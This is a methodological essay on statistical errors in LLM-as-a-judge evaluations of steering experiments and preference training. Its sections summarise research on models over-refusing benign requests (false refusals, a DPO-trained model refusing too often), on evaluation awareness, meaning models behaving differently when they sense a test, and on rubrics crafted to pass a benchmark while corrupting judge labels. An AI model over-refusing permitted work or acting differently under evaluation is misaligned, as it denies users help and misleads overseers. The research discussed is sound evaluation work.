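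Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake in comparisons between models. Two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and a judge decided which answers were correct. The denominator of the correction, Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks right and wrong answers "correct" at the same rate. On biology questions, Mistral Large, as judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. On mathematics, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts gave a gap of 4.6 points in the other direction. For biology, Fiedler also reports a corrected comparison that used one model's error rates for both and confidently ranked the wrong model higher.

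These figures show that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on who wrote the text. The problem could be smaller in a steering experiment, because steered and unsteered replies from a single model may differ less than replies from two models.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the things compared, but adds that finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify shared error rates. In the worked example, J is 0.80 without steering and 0.75 with it, which looks harmless. If steered sensitivity were 0.80 and steered specificity 1.00, J would be 0.80 in both conditions but the judge would still report a false drop of 10 points, so sensitivity and specificity need to be compared separately.

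### What the correction costs

The judge's error rates have to be estimated from replies that both people and the judge have labelled. Each condition needs its own sample, with enough truly enthusiastic replies to estimate the judge's sensitivity and enough other replies to estimate its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations report the raw judged rate without a confidence interval. It proposes a corrected rate with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test replies and the hand-labelled ones.

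A standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from. With n replies that only the judge has labelled, and hand labels that include $m_1$ enthusiastic and $m_0$ other replies, the variance of the corrected rate is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. The factor in front is 1.6 for a J of 0.80 and 11 for a J of 0.30, so a poor judge can make the corrected rate almost useless.

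Suppose the researcher has 1,000 replies per condition that only the judge has labelled, and another 200 per condition that people have labelled too. The raw difference of 8 points has a standard error of 2.2 points and looks highly significant. The correction removes the bias but raises the standard error to 5.0 points. The hand labels alone would give 4.9, so the judge's 2,000 extra verdicts have not made the estimate more precise.

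Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. In the version that Fiedler calls PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the rate people found in the hand-labelled sample, $p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate on the same replies, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on the remaining ones. If people found a rate of 0.62 in the sample, and the judge found 0.60 there and 0.58 on the rest, the sample probably had a slightly higher share of enthusiastic replies. With λ = 0.66, the estimate becomes 0.62 − 0.66 × 0.02, or about 0.61.

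The method sets λ to keep the estimate's variance small. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the hand labels. The table compares the methods on the worked example, where the true difference is zero.

| Method | Average estimate of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −8 points | ±4 |
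| Hand labels only | 0 | ±10 |
| Correction with separate error rates | 0 | ±10 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 0 | ±7 |

Fiedler found in simulations that intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with poor judges. The method requires the hand-labelled replies from each condition to be a random sample of that condition's replies, rather than ones picked because they looked strange.

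The same equations apply to pairwise verdicts if θ is the share of pairs in which people prefer the steered answer. Each steering vector then needs its own human labels, because a judge that compares answers accurately under a random vector may not do so under the tested one.

### Labelling without knowing the condition

Labellers' expectations can also create an effect, so the researcher should mix replies from all conditions, including the random directions, and remove anything that identifies the condition before labelling starts. Strong steering may still be recognizable from repetition or odd phrasing. Asking the labellers afterwards to guess the condition of each reply helps show whether the labelling was blind, since accurate guesses mean it wasn't.

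In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Gemma 3 12B judged whether steered text expressed a concept. The theory predicted that the share of text judged to express it would rise smoothly with steering strength, but when the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the share rose early, dipped and rose again. Reading the replies helped explain the early rise, because they contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A check on unsteered text might have missed this loss of specificity, since few such words appear there.

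The original judge prompt made this mistake likely because it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. The team wrote a stricter prompt with examples, under which a string of words about cruelty and revenge counts as evil but one about guilt, shame and winter doesn't. With the new prompt, the early spike shrank considerably.

Revising the judge's prompt was reasonable, but the team did it after seeing a curve that didn't fit the theory. The new curve is smoother and fits better, but smoothness was the prediction under test, so it can't show that the new labels are right. The new prompt also tells the judge to reject gibberish, which could make it miss evil content at high strengths. A few hundred blind human labels, spread over all strengths and not used to write either prompt, would show which prompt is closer to human judgment.

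### A refusal judge that nearly always agrees

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) remove the component of a steering vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests. To check that the model doesn't start refusing harmless ones, they use GPT-4o to sort the model's replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, counting a partial refusal as half a refusal. GPT-4o's labels differed from a human annotator's in two cases, both of which GPT-4o labelled partial refusal and the human labelled full refusal.

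That is good evidence that the judge can tell refusals from answers, and the effect of the two errors is easy to calculate. One of the test sets has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Calling a full refusal partial removes half a refusal from the count, or 0.2 percentage points. Several of the reported changes on this set are between 0.2 and 0.6 points, so a few such errors in one condition could produce them. The largest change, a rise of 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, is far too big for a few such errors to explain.

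High agreement is also easy to achieve when refusals are rare. The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B had a false refusal rate of 1.2% on these prompts, or about three refusals in 250 replies. A judge that answered "full compliance" every time would agree with a person on about 247 of them, but its sensitivity to refusals would be zero. The useful figure is therefore the share of actual refusals the judge recognised, calculated separately for steered and unsteered replies. If a random sample contains too few refusals, the researcher can oversample prompts that often cause them and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

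The comparison covers only the refusal labels. Li and Kasneci also use GPT-4o to score from 0 to 10 how strongly a reply shows a behaviour such as power-seeking, and a separate judge to decide whether an attack on the model succeeded. Agreement about refusals is weak evidence about the errors of these other judges.

None of the three labels covers broken text, either. The prompt counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it is. If steering turned refusals into nonsense, the measured rate of false refusals could well fall. A fourth label, "unreadable", would prevent this, and a study should report the shares of unreadable responses and refusals in every condition.

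### Adding a second judge

Adding a second judge from another model family can reveal, without human labels, that a judge's errors differ between conditions. Suppose the second judge measures 2 points more enthusiasm than the first on unsteered replies and 9 points more on steered ones. At least one of them must be making different errors under steering. If the gap stays at 2 points, that is some evidence that the errors haven't changed, but both judges could still have changed in the same way.

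Judges that share a prompt are especially likely to make the same errors. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* compared four judge models on the same steered text. The three instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, gave similar curves, while a small base model was unreliable. But a prompt that lets judges accept any loosely related word can mislead all three. Gemma 3 12B also wrote the example texts for the steering vectors, so anything unusual in how it represents joy would affect both the vector and its verdicts.

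Changing the judge's prompt can matter more than changing the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 score whether a model's text showed that it knew it was being tested. They used two rubrics. One had a scale from 0 to 3, with every score defined and an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. The other had a scale from 0 to 100, with only the endpoints defined. On replies from Qwen3-8B, the two sets of scores matched 92.3% of the time on whether the score was above zero. But only 5.4% and 3.1% of the replies scored above zero, so two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree 91.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

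For the Olmo 3 models after fine-tuning, even the rates differed. The 0-to-100 rubric gave 57–67% of the replies a positive score, and the strict rubric gave one to 3–6%. Heidari and colleagues read 80 replies from Qwen and Olmo models that had scored zero on the strict rubric and at least 75 on the 0-to-100 rubric. Only four explicitly mentioned a test or evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role or the instructions in the prompt.

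This supports the strict rubric on unsteered text. But the team never used the second rubric to score steered replies, and acknowledges that it didn't validate the judge against people. It is therefore unknown whether the strict rubric produces the same errors under steering.

### Reading the choice without a judge

Some experiments don't need a judge. If the model has to answer with "A" or "B", a script can read the probabilities of those two tokens. This removes the judge's errors, although steering may still disturb the model's own answer.

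Li and Kasneci used multiple-choice questions in this way to check their behaviour scores. In Qwen2.5-14B, the altered vectors seemed to keep only about 75% of the original effect under positive steering when GPT-4o scored the replies. The answer-token results showed no loss. For two of the three behaviours, the model already gave the target answer about 90% of the time without steering, which left little room for a difference. But power-seeking started at 40% and rose by 14 points with the original vector and 15 with the altered one. The judge may have scored the two sets of replies differently, or the altered vector may have less influence on long text than on a single token. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to assume that the token result is the true one.

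The script should also record the two tokens' combined probability, because the ratio of their probabilities can look normal after the model has stopped answering. The same is true of the expected ratings that Feldhus and colleagues calculated.

### When a coherence filter creates the effect

Many steering studies ask a judge to rate the coherence of replies and drop those that score below a threshold. Dropping these replies can shift a rate even if every remaining label is correct, just as losing unreadable replies can.

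Suppose again that 60 of 100 replies are enthusiastic in both conditions, and that all the unsteered replies pass the filter. Steering garbles some of the steered replies. Enthusiastic replies tend to be short and simple, so the filter drops only 10% of them but 50% of the others. That leaves 54 enthusiastic replies and 20 others, and the rate rises from 0.60 to 0.73. A better judge of enthusiasm would find the same 13-point effect, because the effect comes from replies the filter removed before judging.

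The coherence judge also makes errors, and its error rates may depend on the concept. It might label a cruel or absurd reply incoherent because of what the reply expresses. If steering towards cruelty produced more cruel replies, the filter would then remove more of them, and the measured effect would be too small.

Dropping a prompt from both conditions whenever one of its replies fails keeps the set of prompts the same in both conditions. It doesn't remove the selection, since the remaining prompts are still those on which the steered reply did not fail.

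No rule is right for every question, so researchers should freeze the threshold along with their other settings and report the result with and without the filter. Heidari and colleagues come close to this. They plot the average score for all judged replies, then without those that hit the length limit, and then also without those that contain no reasoning text. They also give the number of replies left each time, which is zero at some strengths. The unsteered condition needs a count too, since they found that the base version of Olmo3-7B returned 48 empty replies to 1,000 prompts without steering.

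If the conclusion survives only with the filter, the researcher should read the dropped replies before believing it.

### Scores that can't go any lower

The steering experiment by Heidari and colleagues also has a floor effect. Their vector contrasts prompts that mention a real user with prompts that mention an AI evaluator. Steering towards the evaluator raised the awareness score, by up to 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B and about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering towards the real user didn't consistently lower the score, but the unsteered averages were between 0.003 and 0.069, so there was almost nothing to lower. The team recognises that the lack of a consistent decrease therefore isn't evidence that the vector works in only one direction.

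False alarms also matter more when the true rate is near zero, because the reported rate is then close to 1 minus the judge's specificity. If 2% of replies truly show awareness and the judge catches 90% of them, a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the reported rate from 3% to 12%. There are too few true cases for missed ones to offset this, so if a change in the judge's errors noticeably shifts the reported rate, it will almost always look like an increase in awareness.

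The increase of 0.2 in Olmo3-32B could come from a fifth of the replies moving from 0 to 1, the score for weak or ambiguous signs. A judge could easily give a 1 by mistake to text that steering had made slightly strange. An average of 1.5 is harder to explain this way, because at least a quarter of the replies must have scored 2 or 3. Heidari and colleagues take an average above 1 to mean that some awareness appears on any prompt, but the average would also be 1.5 if half the replies scored 3 and half scored 0.

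The steering strengths went up to the full average activation norm, and beyond it for one model, so there is a serious possibility that steering raised the score by disturbing the model in a general way. The weaker response to steering in the opposite direction is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. The team used random directions as controls when testing how well its vector classifies prompts and predicts scores. Adding random directions at the same strengths while the model writes would show how much the score rises when the direction has no relevant meaning.

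A finer scale doesn't necessarily remove a floor. The 0-to-100 rubric gave the Olmo models much higher scores, but mainly because it counted something else. A better remedy is to choose prompts on which the unsteered model already shows the behaviour some of the time. For the lighthouse experiment, that means including tasks that the poem beats in about half of the runs, so that a vector can raise or lower its share of wins.

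## Using model-graded labels for evaluation and training

Researchers usually treat a judge's verdicts as labels, meaning records that one answer is better than another, and use them to rank systems or train new models. How much harm the wrong labels do depends on how many there are and whether the errors have something in common.

### Random flips

Suppose people prefer one lighthouse poem to another 90% of the time. A judge would label the pair as they do, except that one label in ten comes out reversed at random. The recorded share is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.5. For any flip probability ε,

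$$p_{\text{recorded}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is the flipping noise described earlier, which here shrinks every lead over one half to 0.8 of its size. As long as ε is below one half, the preferred option stays ahead, and more labels will recover the ranking but not the distances between options. For example, a true share of 0.99 becomes 0.89, so its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.1.

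A flip rate of ε multiplies a win rate's lead over one half by 1 − 2ε, so detecting that lead takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. At a flip rate of 10%, it takes 1.6 times as many, and at 30%, 6.3 times.

The same factor appears in the theory of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the pairs themselves, by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct its loss for random flips. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for a label and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss for the same label reversed, they use

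$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean label. For a simplified class of models, the remaining error is provably at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs, and ε is the flip rate. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, which it rarely is, so in practice it is tuned by cross-validation.

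Reversed labels still make training less effective when the amount of data is fixed. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the training labels in a safety dataset. Every training method did worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to them.

In real data, preference labels flip more often when the two responses are close in quality. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability, and a pair with a flip probability of 0.5 doesn't affect training because its label carries no information.

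Errors are "random" here if they share no pattern that a trained model could learn. Across thousands of pairs, such errors act like random label flips, even though a judge at temperature 0 may give the same wrong label every time it grades a given pair.

### Errors that point the same way

Now suppose the judge gives an answer a bonus of γ for every extra 100 words. If u is an answer's quality and ℓ its length in hundreds of words, the judge picks A with probability

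$$q = \sigma\big((u_A - u_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model is a model that learns from such labels to give a single answer a score r. Training chooses the scores that maximize the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, which adds up log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser) over all pairs. Over many labels, a pair like this one contributes on average

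$$q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-q)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(r_A − r_B) = q, and therefore

$$r_A - r_B = (u_A - u_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The length bonus does not depend on the number of labels. The reward model learns this bonus as accurately as it learns quality, and a million more labels only make the estimate more precise. With γ = 0.4 per 100 words, a poem that is better by 0.5 but 200 words shorter has log-odds of −0.3, so the judge picks it 43% of the time and the reward model ranks it below the worse poem.

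DPO maximizes the same likelihood but replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a bonus of 0.4 for the longer answer would, at the optimum, raise its odds over the shorter one by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Training magnifies real differences in quality in the same way, and it normally stops well short of this optimum.

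A judge's preference for longer answers is a bias only to the extent that it is stronger than people's. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the usable comparisons.

Switching to a trained reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favour longer answers too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that irrelevant features swayed both strong reward models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older general model.

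*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether to accept answers to questions about videos, after seeing a few worked examples. When a quarter of the examples were acceptances, it wrongly accepted 33 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 30. Almost a third of its labels were wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled out, so its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human one. When three quarters of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. Similar numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections don't prove that the errors were random, because the judge could have accepted bad long answers and rejected good short ones.

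### A rubric that passes its benchmark

Researchers usually test a judge on a benchmark with known preferences and then use it on other data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (titled *When Rubrics Backfire* in the conference abstract), Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that this test misses. They changed only the rubric, the part of the judge prompt that sets out the criteria, and looked for edits that kept the judge's accuracy on the benchmark but lowered it on a second dataset, the target.

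To find such edits deliberately, the team had another model rewrite the rubric many times. From the versions that passed the benchmark test, they kept the one that did worst on a sample of the target data. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the dataset's own labels, on 1,000 new pairs from each dataset. In the last column, the search for better rubrics used only the benchmark.

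| Benchmark → target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, benchmark-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | 0.604 |
| UltraFeedback → creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | 0.582 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | 0.850 |
| Anthropic hh-rlhf → PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | 0.651 |

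The first two rows concern helpfulness and the last two harmlessness. The widely quoted 27.9% fall, in the third row, is in percentage points and leaves the judge little better than chance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4, so the benchmark in the first two rows measures agreement with another model, although Ding and colleagues describe all the datasets as human preference data.

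The last column is a better guide to what ordinary editing might do. Accuracy there changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, and even these figures may be too pessimistic because, according to the appendix, every method chose as its final rubric the one with the lowest target accuracy among those that passed the benchmark. The 27.9 points measure how much damage a rubric can do while passing the benchmark, rather than the damage from a typical revision.

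#### Did the edits keep the criterion?

Ding and colleagues describe the edits as natural and criterion-preserving. In blind comparisons, people and two language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. But one original helpfulness rubric lists depth and level of detail as factors to consider, while under the edited version, the judge should penalize extra context unless the user asked for it. A careful reader could spot that change but couldn't tell that it would hardly affect accuracy on one dataset and lower it by several points on another.

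The edited harmlessness rubric puts more weight on not engaging with a harmful premise. In one pair, the assistants were asked "Do you cheat when playing games?" One denied cheating and explained that it is unfair, and the other only denied it. With the original rubric, the judge chose the answer with the explanation, which matched the dataset's label, and with the edited rubric it chose the bare denial. It's hard to call either verdict wrong, so some of the lost accuracy reflects a change in preference. But if a judge applies that preference to every pair, any model trained on its labels will learn it.

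The edited rubrics also lowered target accuracy by 2 to 22 points when two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, used them unchanged.

#### From the labels into the trained model

Ding and colleagues tested whether the drift carries over to models trained on the judge's labels. They had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one, and then trained small Gemma and Llama models on the labels with DPO. For harmlessness they used uncensored models, so that earlier safety training would interfere less.

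Every model generated four answers to each of 1,000 new prompts per dataset, and a reward model selected the best of each model's four. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the selected answers. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the Llama model trained with the edited rubric beat the one trained with the original.

| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
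| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

These models used the rubrics from the first and last rows of the earlier table, where target accuracy had fallen by 9.5 and 7.1 points. The experiment doesn't cover the rubric with the 27.9-point fall.

The worst result, 23.9%, is on benchmark prompts, although the judge's benchmark accuracy had risen slightly. Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong but not which responses its errors favour. Two judges can both be wrong on 31% of pairs and so get the same benchmark score. If one makes varied errors and the other favours refusals, only the second judge's labels train a model to refuse. In a case study from the paper, the model trained with the edited harmlessness rubric refused benign requests too often.

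The helpfulness figures call for some caution because DeepSeek-V3's instructions for comparing the trained models favoured the one trained with the original rubric. They listed the same qualities as that rubric, including depth and level of detail. A separate reward model gave similar win rates, around 40%, which is better evidence that the answers got worse.

### Which error each remedy removes

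Having the judge compare each pair in both orders removes most of the position bias from a label, but it doesn't remove a bias toward longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length.

Pooling labels from several templates averages out the part of a bias that differs between wordings, but the part they share remains. If three templates give length bonuses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the pooled labels have a bonus of about 0.4, which avoids the risk of choosing only the template with the 0.7 bonus.

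Ding and colleagues added two or four worked examples, judged by the original standard, to the judge prompt, but this did little to reduce the loss. Qwen3-14B's loss shrank from 27.9 points to 25.3, and the loss in the other three settings changed by half a point or less. On one set of questions, adding two examples lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.512. An unbalanced set of examples can also introduce a new bias, as it did in the judge of video answers.

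#### Nine judges with two votes

Voting across several judges, like voting across repeated runs, removes only independent errors. Kohli (2026) tested how independent judges' errors are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

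The majority of the nine was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but no shared mistakes would have reached about 94%. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind forever would raise it only to 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

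The result was similar for pairwise preferences. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. In the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they agreed.

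Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. A panel also protects researchers from picking a poor judge when they have no human labels to show which is best, an advantage the comparison doesn't capture.

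Judges that use the same rubric also share its faults. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, taking the majority verdict of three judges reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.7 in the worst case, and from 9.5 to 5.8 in the best. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did more for helpfulness, but it did not reduce the 27.9-point loss. The rubric with that loss had even improved the judge's accuracy on the second benchmark.

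#### Learning how to combine the judges

A program can learn how much weight to give each judge's vote instead of counting all votes equally, but reweighting can't add information that all the judges lack. Kohli tried several such methods, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on a different problem. Ten judges scored 2,000 answers, each for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. A model playing 14 personas, from a child to a chief executive, gave the answers overall scores. A learned combination of the judges' scores explained 58% of the variation in the overall scores, compared with 50% for a plain average. A linear regression reached 54%, so about half of the gain came from simple rescaling.

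They then simulated changes to the rubrics by making judges harsher, more generous or less willing to give extreme scores. The plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. But each judge still ranked the answers in the same order after these changes. If a judge lowers every score by one point, for example, the same answer still wins each pair. The edits by Ding and colleagues changed which answer won, and rescaling a judge's scores can't undo that.

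Learned combinations also depend on the labels used to train them. They tolerated random noise in up to 30% of the training scores, but consistent distortions did more harm. Because the "human" scores came from a model, the study can't show how well the method predicts what people prefer.

#### Leaving out the unstable pairs

The researcher can also drop pairs whose winner changes with the order. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, the verdict in the first order matched the reference on 60–69% of the stable pairs and 47–51% of the unstable ones, which is about chance. If the rates are 65% and 49% and a fifth of the pairs are unstable, dropping the unstable pairs raises accuracy from 62% to 65%. The stable wrong labels remain, however, and they are the most likely to share a bias.

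Dropping pairs also changes the sample. Most of the dropped pairs are close, so a ranking based on the rest will probably exaggerate the gap between two systems. Asking the judge for its confidence would be a poor substitute, because Dutta and Moharir found that judges reported high confidence even in verdicts that a follow-up message easily overturned.

Another filter drops pairs on which a separately trained reward model disagrees with the label. According to *When Data is the Algorithm*, this improved the trained models on almost all benchmarks. The filter should remove many random flips, as well as biases that the reward model doesn't share. If the judge and the reward model both favour long answers, that bias will remain in the data.

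### Why researchers use model labels anyway

Ding and colleagues needed 80,000 verdicts for helpfulness alone, because the judge labelled two 20,000-pair datasets with each of two rubrics. A person judging one pair a minute would need more than 1,300 hours to do this. Few groups could pay people to repeat that work after revising the rubric.

With the original rubrics, Qwen3-14B agreed with the datasets on only 62% to 73% of the pairs in the settings used for training, but the reward models still scored the models trained on its labels higher than the untrained ones. The theory predicts this improvement if many of the labeling errors are random.

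Language model judges have agreed well with people in some studies, and the best-known example is GPT-4's agreement with experts in the 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues. Sprejer and colleagues cite evidence that models can label data as well as crowd workers or better, and do it faster and more cheaply. They also cite a 2025 study by Ashok and May in which adding about 10% human data was enough to match fully human data. But agreement depends on the task. The judge of video answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 to 0.36 with people, while people reached 0.69 with each other.

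Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed for evaluation by more than half.

### Which checks each use needs

A judge's bias matters for ranking two systems if they differ in the feature the judge favours. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y 55% of the time, but X's answers are 100 words shorter. If the judge gives longer answers a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds per 100 words, it prefers X only 45% of the time, and more comparisons make the wrong ranking look more certain. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would instead leave X ahead at 54%. If both systems write answers of the same length, the length bonus cancels.

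Labeling errors matter more in training than in evaluation, because the trained model can learn any consistent bias in the labels and apply it to new prompts. The human check therefore has to use the kind of data the judge will label, and the researcher should look at what the wrong labels have in common.

Evidence for a claim about what a model itself prefers has to come from that model's own choices. A panel of other judges can't help, because their verdicts don't measure that model's preferences.

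| Use | Most harmful error | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two systems | A bias towards something that one system does more than the other | Both orders and at least two judge prompts; human labels on a random sample of the comparisons; the ranking repeated on pairs of similar length |
| Training data | Any consistent bias, even if benchmark accuracy is good | Human labels on a sample of the training pairs; wrong labels sorted by length, tone and refusal; a small trial run, with people comparing the trained model's answers; all of this again after any change to the rubric |
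| Claims about what a model itself prefers | Effects of slot or wording, and general disturbance under steering | Repeated choices in both orders and several wordings; for steering, at least 19 irrelevant directions at the same strength; if a second model reads the replies, blind human labels in every condition |
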